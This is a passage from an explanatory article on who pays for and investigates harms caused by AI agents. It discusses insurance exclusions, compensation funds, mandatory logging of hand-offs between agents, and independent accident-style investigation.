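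Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues, Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have sought to exclude some AI-related liabilities from their cover. Insurers can absorb many unrelated losses, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A compensation fund is better suited to harm with diffuse causes, because victims don't have to identify a defendant. In the United States, a 75-cent tax on most doses of routine vaccines pays for compensation for people injured by vaccines. A flat levy like this gives no single company a reason to be more careful, though a fund could charge more to companies with worse records.

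To make harms traceable, Srinivasan would require companies to log every hand-off between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer, and to give every agent an identity that others can verify. Much of the technology exists, such as the OpenTelemetry project's shared format for recording what agents do. A legal requirement matters because a company that keeps good records voluntarily also creates evidence that could be used against it. The logs would also contain a lot of private information about customers, so the rules would have to limit who can read them and for how long.

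Such a log would have shown within minutes how the plumber's account number got into the claim record. It probably would not have recorded why the insurer added the field without telling its suppliers, but an independent investigator could ask the staff. In aviation and road safety, investigators get candid answers partly because their task is to prevent further accidents, and American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. The EU's AI Office can now demand information and carry out inspections, according to National Law Review, but it can also impose penalties, which gives companies a reason to answer through their lawyers.
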